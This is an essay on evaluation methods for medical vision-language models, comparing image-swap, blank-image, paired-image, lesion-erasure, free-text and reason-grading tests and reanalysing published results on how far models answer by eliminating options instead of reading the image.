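Both medical models lost at least 10 points, while the general ones gained about 2. The medical models led by at least 14 points without the new option, but their lead over InternVL3.5-8B was less than 4 when every question included it. When a question lists only diseases, the solver can assume that something is wrong with the patient, and the medical models may have benefited more from that assumption.

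The scores are less certain than the trend. In the same study's main results, where every question about disease includes the option, MedGemma-4B scored 36.8% and Lingshu-7B 29.6%, both below InternVL3.5-8B's 41.8%.

Butsanets and colleagues suggest that medical models score lower because they are biased against "no pathology seen". Choosing that option too readily would also lower their scores, because they would miss real disease, and some evidence favours this explanation. Without the image, MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen". *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) found a similar tendency with chest radiographs. Medical models that could often identify a finding among positive options did much worse when the list also included its negation, such as "no pneumothorax", and several strong ones chose the negation even though the finding was present.

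To decide between the explanations, a tester would have to count how often each model chooses "no pathology seen" on normal scans and on abnormal ones. The same counts also help in a no-image test. About 28% of the benchmark's images are normal, so a model that always answered "no pathology seen" would score about 28% if the disease questions have the same mix. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a tester who saw only the total could easily mistake a model that always gives the same answer for one that guesses.

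## Changing the image and keeping the options

An image swap tests whether the image decides the model's answer, which a no-image test can't show. The tester replaces the image but keeps the stem and options. If the image decides the answer, the model should change its choice when the new image supports a different option, and its accuracy should fall sharply when the new image is unrelated to the question.

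Replacing the film in the pneumothorax item with one that shows a broken collarbone and healthy lungs makes A the correct option. The radiologist picks A. The colleague on the phone still picks C because he doesn't know the film has changed, and the student in the doorway still picks C because the film still shows lungs. But the junior doctor, who missed the pneumothorax, checks the collarbones as before and picks A. The swap tests whether a solver can recognise the new finding, which may be easier or harder to see than the old one.

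### What each replacement controls for

| Replacement | Appropriate response | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Blank picture or random noise | Decline, or choose "none of the above" | Whether the model answers without any image content |
| Unrelated picture, such as a photograph of a cat | Decline, or choose "none of the above" | Whether any picture at all is enough to get an answer |
| Another patient's image with the same finding | Keep the answer | How often answers change just because the image is a different one |
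| Another patient's image that supports a different option | Change to that option | Whether the answer follows what the image shows |

The choice between a blank picture and noise may not matter much. *PSF-Med* (2026) tried both a white picture and random noise, and the results agreed to within 2% on every measure.

In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models for the BI-RADS category of a mammogram, a standard code for the result. They added "none of the above" to the options, then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank picture, or removed it.

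InternVL3-8B chose "none of the above" for 13.7% of the real mammograms and 91.0% of the replacements, so it reacted to the loss of the mammogram. Qwen2-VL-7B chose it for 91.7% of the replacements, but also for 62.8% of the real mammograms. MedGemma-4B never chose it. Lingshu-7B chose it only when given the photograph, so a tester who used only blank pictures would have concluded that it never chooses it.

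### Using an image that fits a wrong option

Gu and colleagues tried the most demanding kind of swap on 40 NEJM questions whose answers depended on specific visual features. For each question, they searched Google Images for a similar picture showing another of the listed diagnoses, and checked by hand that the picture matched its label. That diagnosis became the correct answer.

| Model | Original images | Substituted images | Change |
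|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | −31.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | −33.3 points |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | −24.2 points |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | −34.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | +5.0 points |

(These percentages fit 120 answers better than 40, and the printed examples show three substitute images per question.)

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned associations between images and answers instead of interpreting the images. But the scores also show that the models responded to the new images. A model that ignored the image would repeat its original answers. Since 83.3% of GPT-5's original answers were the old diagnosis, it would have scored at most 16.7% on the new images by repeating them, but it scored 51.7%.

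The new images may also be harder, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, because the finding may be less obvious or the diagnosis more ambiguous. In one example that suggests this, the original image shows a Chiari I malformation, in which part of the brain extends down through the base of the skull. When they substituted an image labelled as a cerebral aneurysm, all five models chose Paget disease, a bone disorder, rather than keeping the old answer. Their agreement on the same wrong option is a reason to re-examine the image.

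The dermatomyositis item looks more like a failure to update the answer. Four of the five models still chose dermatomyositis when shown a picture of porphyria, although four of the five correctly switched when shown a picture of endocarditis.

A tester should therefore count how often a model keeps the old answer and how often it switches to a third option. Having doctors answer both versions would also help, since a similar drop in their scores would mean that the new images are harder.

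GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 all scored higher than GPT-4o on the new images, so GPT-4o's small gain doesn't make it the most reliable model. It got only 36.7% of the original questions right, which left its score less room to fall.

### Swapping chest radiographs

In June 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues published a much larger test that also included swaps that should not change the answer. They used 1,852 yes-or-no questions about whether a finding was present on a chest radiograph. For each question, they substituted a radiograph from another patient with the same label for that finding, and then one with the opposite label. They took the questions that a system had originally answered correctly and calculated three measures:

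- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of these answers that stay the same when the new radiograph has the same label. Despite the name, a high rate is not a fault, because the old answer is still correct.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change when the new radiograph has the opposite label. Ideally, all of them would.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is how much more often the answers change when the label changes than when it doesn't:

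SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

For example, Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the image swap changed the label and 22.3% when it didn't, a difference of 31.3 points. The published premium is 30.9 because it covers only questions that the model answered under both swaps. The premium is zero for a system that ignores the image and 100 for one that always follows the label. It should be about zero for a system that changes its answers at random.

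The study included three controls. Two were language models that received only the question. The third, RAD-DINO, received only the image. It combines an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding.

| System | Input | UAR | OFR | SSP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Image only | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and question | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8% |
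| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and question | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and question | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and question | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and question | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7% |

The accuracy column also covers 696 questions about whether a sentence from a report was accurate, except for RAD-DINO, which can't read sentences.

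LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, so its swap results match those of the models that had no image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. The opposite-label swap alone would have suggested that the image guided 15% of the model's correct answers.

MedGemma-27B-text scored higher than both of them without seeing a radiograph, helped by the questions where "yes" was always the right answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, is the fairer measure for questions that need the radiograph. On those questions, MedGemma-27B-text had a balanced accuracy of 53.0%, close to the 50% that a constant answer would get, while Gemma-4-26B had 63.4%.

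The three vision-language models that followed the label still kept about half of their correct answers when the radiograph was swapped for one that had the opposite answer, but RAD-DINO also kept 40% of its answers. A flip rate of 100% is not a realistic target, because some of the films are hard to read and some labels, which a program extracted from written reports, are probably wrong.

Radiologists' scores give a rough idea of what is realistic. Two radiologists read 200 films, half with the finding and half without, and scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%. On a balanced set like this, doubling the accuracy and subtracting 100 gives a figure comparable to the premium. The radiologists would get 72 and 64, and the best system would get 46.

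The averages also combine very different results for different findings. Gemma-4-26B, MedGemma-1.5-4B, Qwen3-VL-32B and RAD-DINO changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Three of the four changed fewer than 6% of their answers about atelectasis, where part of the lung has collapsed. A hospital could infer little from a single premium for "chest radiographs" about whether a model can detect atelectasis.

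Lotfinia and colleagues also placed a black rectangle over the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The three vision-language models that followed the label changed 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. When the rectangle covered an area of the same size elsewhere, they changed 9.6% to 15.3%. The models therefore depend partly on the marked area. But with the marked area covered, one radiologist changed only 13.3% of correct answers and the other changed 38.4%, so keeping an answer doesn't prove that a solver ignored the finding. Some of the evidence may lie outside the rectangle.

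The amount of text in the stem also affects swap results. In *ModaLens* (2026), swapping the radiograph changed 20.9% of MedGemma-27B's answers when the model had only the question, but 4.3% when it also had the radiology report. It is unclear from these rates how many answers should have changed, because the new radiograph usually came from the same patient and may often have shown the same findings. To interpret the change rate, a tester needs to know the correct answer for the new image.

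### Does training on text weaken the use of images?

Developers often improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, the model might learn to rely on clues in the text and neglect the image. Training on questions without images seems especially likely to cause this.

In March, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) tested this on three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained on about 23,000 text-only medical questions, and one trained on medical questions with images. Each version answered 400 questions, 100 from each of four sets, with the real image, a plain grey image, and a random image from the same set.

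| Version | Accuracy, real image | Accuracy, grey image | Accuracy, random image | Answers changed by the random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

On average, training on text did not raise accuracy or make the answers less sensitive to the image. Training with images did both, but it raised accuracy by only 2.3 points.

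Zafar and colleagues emphasise one result that seems to point the other way. On PathVQA, the text-trained version scored 56% with the right images and 65% with random ones. But the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 21 points worse with the right images to 5 points better, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The clearest sign of a problem comes from PMC-VQA, the source of the image-based training questions. The image-trained version's accuracy on this set rose from 50% to 57% with the right images, but from 25% to 44% with random ones. The model presumably learned patterns in the questions and answers that work whatever the image shows.

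Accuracy alone can't show how much a model's answers depend on the image. On VQA-RAD, the text-trained and image-trained versions both scored 63%, but substituting a random image changed 42% of the text-trained version's answers and only 29% of the image-trained version's.

A July follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), makes these results harder to interpret. It reports the same average accuracies for the random-image condition, but describes the images as the original pictures cut into squares and scrambled. A scrambled picture keeps the original's colours and textures, so an unchanged answer would be less surprising than with a different picture.

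The follow-up found no significant improvement in accuracy or image use from either kind of training. With no image, the original model scored 34.5%, the text-trained version 47.0% and the image-trained version 54.8%. This suggests both kinds of training made the model better at answering from text. However, the original did 9 points better with a grey picture than with none, so refusals or badly formatted answers may have lowered its no-image score.

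### One question for two images

A question writer can also build the image swap into the test by pairing each question with two images that have opposite correct answers. The solver gets credit only if both answers are correct.

Suppose the question is "Which lung has collapsed?", the options are left and right, and one film shows a collapsed left lung while the other shows a collapsed right lung. A solver that guesses at random, separately for each film, gets both right 25% of the time. A solver that ignores the image and answers consistently gives the same answer for both films, however it eliminates options from the text. It gets one right and one wrong, so it scores 50% on the individual questions but 0% on the pairs.

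In *MediConfusion*, Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2025) built a set of 176 such pairs from published radiology images. They looked for images that an encoder trained on medical pictures represented as nearly identical but a general image encoder represented differently. GPT-4 wrote a two-option question for each pair from the image captions, and a radiologist revised the questions and rejected bad ones.

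Twelve of the 13 models got fewer than 25% of the pairs right. Sepehri and colleagues describe this as worse than random guessing, which is true of the score but misleading about the models. A random guesser gets some pairs right because its answer sometimes changes by chance, but a model that gives the same answer whenever it is unsure can't get pairs right that way.

It helps to count the pairs in which the model got neither image right. The figures below follow from the published percentages.

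| Solver | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (expected) | 44 | 88 | 44 |
| Ignoring the image | 0 | 176 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 15 | 149 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 132 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 110 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 114 | 10 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got almost the same number of pairs right. But GPT-4o got both images right three times as often as it got both wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did each about equally often, as it would if it changed its answers at random. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only slightly above 25%, yet it got both right five times as often as both wrong. These models are long out of date, but the same comparison would be useful for newer ones.

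The count also helps in judging attempts to improve the score. *DoubleTake* (2026) compared the images in each pair and raised a Gemini 2.0 model's correct pairs from 52 to 77. The pairs with neither image right also rose, from 10 to 27, so part of the gain came from giving different answers more often. Comparing the images also makes the test easier, because a solver that knows the two answers must differ can get both right half the time with a single random guess. A tester should therefore show the images separately and not mention that they form a pair.

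An earlier set, ProbMed, pairs questions instead of images. In *Worse than Random?*, Yan, He and colleagues (2024) took 6,303 medical images and asked models about something that was there, such as a particular finding, and then about something that wasn't. A model that always says yes gets no pairs right. GPT-4o answered 76.3% of the individual questions correctly but 55.6% of the pairs.

Most of that drop is expected from requiring two correct answers. If a model gets each question right 76.3% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both right 58.2% of the time. The design also can't show that a model used the image, because the image never changes. A model could reject the false finding just because it is unlikely in that part of the body. MediConfusion changes the image and keeps the question and options the same, so only the image can separate the two answers.

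### When the wrong part of the image changes the answer

Two images from different patients differ in more than the finding. Suppose a tester replaces the pneumothorax film with a close-up of a dislocated shoulder. The student in the doorway sees only that the picture shows a shoulder, but that is enough to switch the answer to dislocation and pass the swap test by coarse visual elimination. Some MediConfusion questions may have the same weakness, because the images in each pair look clearly different to a doctor.

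Subtler differences can have the same effect. A patient with a pneumothorax may have a chest tube to drain the air, and a model that notices the tube could answer correctly without seeing the edge of the lung. Lotfinia and colleagues matched their radiographs only on the label, so the new film could differ in devices, other findings or the direction of the X-ray beam. On the 680 questions where that direction was the same in all three films, the premiums of the four systems that followed the label ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on all the questions. Those 680 questions may differ from the rest in other ways, but the lower premiums suggest that some of the changes had little to do with the finding.

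Erasing only the lesion is a stricter test. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, nine commercial models also answered yes-or-no questions about 219 images edited in this way. To check whether the models were merely reacting to the editing, the researchers also made control images, in which they left the lesion alone and edited an area of the same shape elsewhere. With the lesion erased, the models still reported it in a share of images that ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 4 Argon to 61.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

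When the researchers replaced 183 of the images with plain grey ones, none of the models reported a lesion. A blank-image test would therefore have shown that these models depended entirely on the image, but not that they often relied on the wrong part of it.

Some of the erasures were imperfect. Specialists who didn't know which images had been edited still saw the finding in 16 of a sample of 36 edited images. On the other 20, which they judged free of it, the nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time on average. Something else in the picture, such as the surrounding tissue or an instrument, must have prompted many of those answers.

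A model can also learn to pass this test without improving on ordinary images. The researchers trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images, and it reported the finding in only 9.6% of the images from which it had been erased. They then gave it 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from one patient, with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. It was no better than the untrained version at telling the two frames apart. A tester who uses edited images should therefore also include unedited pairs.

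## Asking for an answer before showing any options

A model can't eliminate options it hasn't seen, so a tester can ask it for a free-text answer before showing any options, then compare its score on these answers with its score on the ordinary multiple-choice version. The image and the stem stay the same, so the difference in scores shows how much the list of options helps. However, somebody has to decide whether each written answer is right.

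### Three ways to ask the same question

With the options shown from the start:

1. The tester shows the image, the stem and the options.
2. The model reasons about all of them and gives a letter.
3. A program compares the letter with the answer key.

With a free-text answer only:

1. The tester shows the image and the stem.
2. The model reasons and writes an answer, such as "right-sided pneumothorax".
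3. A person or another model decides whether the answer means the same as the correct option.

With the answer first and the options afterwards:

1. The tester shows the image and the stem.
2. The model reasons and writes an answer.
3. The tester reveals the options, and either the model or a separate matcher picks the one that fits the written answer.
4. A program compares the letter with the answer key.

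The radiologist gets the mark on the pneumothorax item however the question is asked. The junior doctor, who missed the collapsed lung, writes "normal chest" in the free-text version and gets no mark. Under the answer-first procedure, the junior doctor's mark depends on the rules for step 3. If the junior doctor may only match "normal chest" to an option, no option fits. If the junior doctor may reconsider, they can eliminate the other four options as before, leaving C.

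### How elimination comes back at the last step

Raman and colleagues had this problem with text questions. They made ordinary language models give a single letter at the last step, which gave the models little chance to weigh the options. But reasoning models always write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can discard options and override what they wrote earlier.

The results suggest that they do. Reasoning models scored higher when they answered before seeing the options than when they saw the options from the start, although the answer-first scoring helped them by accepting either a correct written answer or a correct final letter.

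One remedy is to switch off reasoning for the last step, as Raman and colleagues did with the Qwen3 models, which allow it. This can lower scores for a different reason, because some models picked the wrong letter after writing the right answer. Llama 3 8B did so 0.8% of the time and Qwen2.5 32B 67.5% of the time.

A safer remedy is to give the last step to a separate matcher that isn't given the image or the patient history, so it has no medical grounds for ruling anything out. The matcher also needs to be able to reject every option. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), which deals with video questions, the matcher must return "none" if no option reasonably matches. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), by contrast, the matcher must choose the closest option even if the written answer is imperfect or incomplete.

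The student in the doorway would still get credit under the second rule. If the student writes "some kind of lung problem", the matcher eliminates the other options and picks C, because C is the only lung condition on the list.

Passing too much text to the evaluator carries a similar risk. *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (2025) gives its evaluator the model's full reasoning and lets the model describe the properties of the answer instead of naming it. A long description may let the evaluator rule out four options even if it contains no diagnosis. For medical images, it seems better to pass on only the final diagnosis, in one line.

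### Measuring what the options add

Some of the gain from seeing options is plain luck, since a model can guess a letter but can hardly guess a diagnosis out of nowhere. Raman and colleagues allow for this in a measure they call exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

A_MC is the accuracy with options, A_FT is the accuracy in free text and k is the number of options. To see what E measures, take a solver that knows the answer to a share A_FT of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Its average score with options is A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k. Subtracting this from A_MC gives the same E:

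E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

E is the excess over a solver that either knows the answer or guesses at random. It is zero for that solver and negative if the options hurt more than they help.

Suppose a model scores 65% on five-option questions and 30% on the same questions in free text. If it knew 30% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, it would score 30 + 70/5, or 44%, with options, so E is 65 − 44, or 21 points. Without the options, the model gets 35 fewer answers right per 100 questions. Blind guessing accounts for 14 of these, and E is the other 21. Raman and colleagues describe E as the number of correct answers lost when the options are removed, which isn't quite right because that number includes the 14 from guessing.

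The free-text score is also the second measurement that the accuracy formula needed. If it equals the recognition rate, and if the solver never discards the correct option, then the number of distractors eliminated per unrecognised item is:

m = k − (1 − A_FT)/(A_MC − A_FT)

For the model above, this is 5 − 0.70/0.35, or three distractors.

The first of those conditions can fail in two ways. The patient history can give the diagnosis away, so a correct free-text answer doesn't prove recognition. The tester can check for this by repeating the free-text test without the image. Also, a doctor who reads "pneumothorax" on the list may look again at the edge of the lung and see the line for the first time. E counts this prompted recognition as exploitation.

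E also has a ceiling of (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k, which makes strong models hard to compare. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% in free text, so on four-option questions its E could be at most 17 points, however much the model relied on the options. Testers who compare models should report the ceiling next to each E.

### Results on text benchmarks

In the main comparison by Raman and colleagues, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options than without, and reasoning models gained even more. o3 must be an exception, since its free-text score was only 22.7 points below the maximum. When the researchers added the expected benefit of guessing to the free-text scores, nearly every model still scored higher with the options.

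When reasoning models got a question right with options and wrong without, they had picked the option closest to their own wrong answer only about 23% of the time, the researchers found. Most of these gains therefore probably didn't come from harmless corrections of small slips, such as a model working out 41.7, finding 42 on the list and picking it.

They also subtracted each model's score from the options alone. All but one of the models they compared this way still gained from seeing the question and the options together. Even with reasoning switched off at the last step, the Qwen3 models gained more than any non-reasoning model.

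I would expect the size of these gaps to transfer poorly to medical images.

The program that marked the free-text answers could compare only numbers and formulas, so the comparison over-represents questions with those kinds of answers. A solver can check each option for an equation by substituting it in, but can't check "pneumothorax" against an X-ray this way.

### Medical cases in text

Two studies from November 2026 compared models' accuracy with and without answer options on written medical cases. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 1,035 cases and revealed the findings over several turns of a conversation. Average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 questions. Accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without, a drop of 31.3 points before rounding.

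| Study | Question set | With options | Free text | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | MedQA | 73.7% | 55.8% | 17.9 |
| Fang and colleagues | MedMCQA | 85.7% | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Fang and colleagues | MedBullets (exam preparation) | 63.1% | 39.3% | 23.8 |
| Fang and colleagues | Skin cases, public | 79.7% | 44.3% | 35.4 |
| Fang and colleagues | Skin cases, written by dermatologists | 86.9% | 62.2% | 24.7 |
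| Nananukul and Kejriwal | MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 |

Guessing explains part of each drop. Assuming four options per question, E is about 19 points for the average model in the second study and about 9 in the first, although a few questions in the first study had five options.

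The newer and stronger models' scores also fell. GPT-5.6 Luna, which Nananukul and Kejriwal ran in September 2026, fell from 89.8% to 65.9%, for an E of 15 points. The two MedGemma models, built for medicine, had the largest drops of the twelve. MedGemma 4B fell from 78.8% to 38.8%, for an E of 25 points.

The options might remind a model of a question it saw in training, but this probably isn't the main way they help. Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked each model to reconstruct the missing question from its options. Hiding the options lowered accuracy by 25.5 points on the questions a model could reconstruct and by 32.6 points on the rest. If reminders were the main benefit, the drop should have been larger on the questions the model could reconstruct.

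The MedMCQA rows stand out because the same source of questions produced a drop of 14.1 points in one study and 35.6 in the other. Both studies tested MedGemma 27B, which dropped 13.8 points in the first and 41.4 in the second. The studies used different prompts and graders, and they also chose different questions. Fang and colleagues used only questions that ask for a diagnosis. Nananukul and Kejriwal took a general sample and describe no filter for questions that make sense without options. One of their questions asks for "the true statement" about a milk tooth, which nobody could answer without seeing the statements. Questions like this must account for some of the 31.3 points.

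### Medical images

There is less evidence on images. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) reports results in both formats on CareQA-Vision, a set of medical and nursing questions with images. Aloe-Vision-72B scored 77.6% on multiple-choice questions and 49.6% on open-ended ones, and the smaller HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B scored 50.3% and 16.9%. These percentages are consistent with 165 multiple-choice questions and 272 open-ended ones, so the two scores don't seem to come from the same items and shouldn't be used to calculate E.

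Changing the question format could also change which model looks best. *PathOPEN* (Naeem, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on tissue images with questions written by pathologists. Patho-R1 fell from first on multiple choice to fifth on open-ended questions, while LLaVA-Med rose from fifth to second.

These reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because they seem to come from rankings averaged over several datasets, and those datasets differ between the formats. Naeem and colleagues report a correlation of 0.20 between the two averaged rankings, which fits the reversals. On the PathOPEN images alone, the correlation was 0.54, which is too high to produce reversals this large. With only six models, a correlation of 0.54 is also compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

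Another problem is that Naeem and colleagues scored open-ended answers by how many words they shared with the reference answer. A model that writes "air in the pleural space" would score almost nothing if the reference answer were "pneumothorax", and a fluent wrong diagnosis could score higher. So the study gives a good reason to report the formats separately, but it doesn't show that Patho-R1 answers by elimination.

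### The challenge entry that scored 93%

*Option-Aware Retrieval and Task-Specific VLM Adaptation for Medical VQA* (Kirscher, Koser and Pirk, 2026) describes an entry to MedReason 2026, a competition on medical image questions. The entry scored 93.2% on multiple choice, against 29.4% for the organisers' baseline, but did worse than the baseline on open-ended questions. There it scored 1.245 out of 4 for agreement with the reference answer, against the baseline's 1.588, and 1.995 out of 4 for visual accuracy, against the baseline's 2.696.

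The multiple-choice and open-ended results came from two different models, so they don't show that a single model can choose diagnoses but can't read images. The researchers took a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, left its weights unchanged and trained two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. One adapter answered the multiple-choice questions and the other wrote the open-ended answers. The baseline was an untrained model with 7 billion parameters, so the open-ended comparison is also between a smaller model and a larger one.

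An earlier version of the entry allows a closer comparison, because it used the multiple-choice adapter for open-ended questions too. A single reviewer checked 20 of its open-ended answers and found fault with all of them, and 14 referred to the wrong type of image or the wrong part of the body. These errors are evidence against the model's ability to read scans, but training a model to return letters may also make its writing worse, and 20 answers is a very small sample.

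There is better evidence that the multiple-choice questions could often be answered without the images. Kirscher and colleagues built a method that compared the text of each option with the correct answers to similar training questions. Without using the test image, it got 115 of 200 five-option questions right, or 57.5%. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model, which had the images, got 50. An adapter trained on thousands of these questions could have learned the same patterns. The researchers leave tests without the images to future work, so nobody knows how much of the 93.2% depends on the images.

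Of the 16 ranked teams, 15 beat the baseline on multiple choice, but only one beat it on visual accuracy.

### Is free text simply harder?

A model can lose marks on free-text answers for reasons unrelated to elimination. For the pneumothorax item, it might write "air in the pleural space", which paraphrases the correct option. It might instead write "collapsed lung", which is looser because a lung can collapse for other reasons, or "tension pneumothorax", which is more specific than the film may support. A grader has to decide whether to accept each of these answers, a problem that doesn't arise when the model picks from listed options.

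Ranario and colleagues found that accuracy on their plant images was 12 to 28 points lower in free text. They suggest that some of the free-text answers described the disease correctly without using the dataset's name for it.

The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of format. Fang and colleagues first matched answers to options by similarity of wording, then asked GPT-5-mini to judge any left unresolved. GPT-5-mini's own free-text answers scored 50.0% by wording alone, and the same answers scored 75.9% with the judge. Its score with options works out at about 94%, so its E is about 32 points by the first method and 12 by the second.

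The judge seems to have accepted too many answers. Two resident physicians who reviewed a sample confirmed the judge's accepted matches in 46 of 67 ratings, and found a match it had missed in only 1 of 68. Most of the disputed answers named a related condition or a more specific form of the right one. If about the same share of GPT-5-mini's extra marks were wrongly given, its free-text score would be roughly 68%.

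Model judges show the same leniency towards pathology answers. In Naeem and colleagues' study, one judge rated 43.2% of wrong answers as near misses, compared with 14.6% for the pathologists. *MedGEN-Bench* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found only moderate agreement between a model judge and clinicians, although most of its tasks required an image rather than a diagnosis.

Nananukul and Kejriwal got a much better result, with an expert accepting 49 of 50 verdicts from their judge. The judge's task was easier, because it compared each answer only with the correct option. The expert was a veterinarian, though, and 50 verdicts are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

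Before running any model, a tester can reduce these problems by having clinicians list accepted synonyms for each correct option and decide how much detail an answer needs. Fang and colleagues gave their judge general rules of this kind. For example, a different stage or severity of the same disease counts as a match, but a complication of it doesn't.

No list will cover everything a model might write, so clinicians, preferably two, should grade the answers the list doesn't settle, without knowing which model wrote them. They should also check a sample of the automatic verdicts, including both acceptances and rejections. The residents in *ROUNDS* agreed on 84.6% of the answers, which gives an idea of how much precision to expect from any free-text score.

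The last step is to compare the formats only on questions that work in both. Raman and colleagues removed questions whose stems mention the options (for example, "which of the following") or break off mid-sentence. This cut one benchmark from 12,032 questions to 7,130. They then ran the correct options through the marking program and dropped every question whose answer it couldn't process.

Their filter also removes usable questions, as they acknowledge. For example, "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" needs only a small change to work without options. A clinician could reword such stems, then check each one with its image, but without the options, to confirm that it has one particular answer. If the clinician can't tell what answer is expected, a model's failure to give it isn't evidence that the model relies on elimination.

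## Checking the findings and reasons a model gives

A model can choose the right option for reasons that no doctor would accept, and its score won't show this. A tester can look for bad reasons by asking the model why it rejects each option and grading every reason. The tester can also ask what the image shows, and where in the image each finding is, before asking for a diagnosis.

Checking either the findings or the reasons could distinguish solvers who get the same mark on the pneumothorax item. The junior doctor rejects options based on the film, while the colleague on the phone rejects them based on guesses about exams. If all four solvers had to describe the film, only the radiologist would mention the edge of the collapsed lung.

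### Grading the reason for each rejection

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (October 2026) graded such reasons on the Spanish examination that doctors take to get a specialist training post. It tested four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, which answered 62% to 76% of 1,552 questions correctly. The three larger ones would have ranked between about 600th and 3,000th nationally. The models did no worse on the 2025 exam, held after their release, so memorised questions probably don't explain the scores.

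The researchers tested the models' reasons on 108 questions for which doctors had published comments about at least two of the options. For each option, the models had to say whether it was the one to mark and give a one-sentence clinical reason. They then answered the question. A larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each reason with the doctor's comment and labelled the reason as the same as the doctor's, different but sound, or wrong. Reasons that were irrelevant or too vague counted as wrong.

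The table shows how often a correct answer came with at least one distractor rejected for a wrong reason. The last two columns compare accuracy on the 108 questions with and without the request for reasons.

| Model | Correct answers graded | With a wrong reason (95% interval) | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% (27–51%) | 60% | 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% (12–29%) | 77% | 73% |
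| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 15% (9–25%) | 71% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 13% (7–24%) | 77% | 62% |

One question described an ex-smoker whose fingertips had recently become clubbed (swollen and rounded). MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing. Fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing, but the doctor had rejected it because it wouldn't cause clubbing so suddenly.

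A wrong reason doesn't prove that the model answered by elimination. MedGemma may have chosen lung cancer directly, then generated objections to the other options only because the prompt required them. The percentages also depend on how many rejections the judge grades per question. If 5% of a model's reasons were wrong, independently of each other, about 14% of questions with three graded rejections would have at least one wrong reason.

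The models' confidence didn't help identify wrong reasons. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen option when asked only for the answer. This was a fairly good guide to whether an answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the larger models were more confident in the right one about 80% of the time. But among correct answers, average confidence differed by at most 2 points between those with a wrong reason and those without, and in three of the four models it was slightly higher when a reason was wrong. A hospital therefore couldn't save work by checking only the explanations of low-confidence answers.

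Medical training didn't help much either. MedGemma-27B, a medically trained version of Gemma-3-27B, was less overconfident than the original but also 2.3 points less accurate across the eight exams, and it gave wrong reasons about as often.

### How far to trust these percentages

No doctor checked the judge's verdicts, and the judge is known to have made at least one kind of error. A question about diabetic kidney disease included the statement that heavy protein loss in the urine was unlikely. Gemma-3-27B rejected the statement because heavy protein loss is likely, which was also the doctor's reason. The judge marked this reason as wrong, and made the same error with two of the other models. Errors like this inflate the percentages, although the judge may also have accepted some bad reasons.

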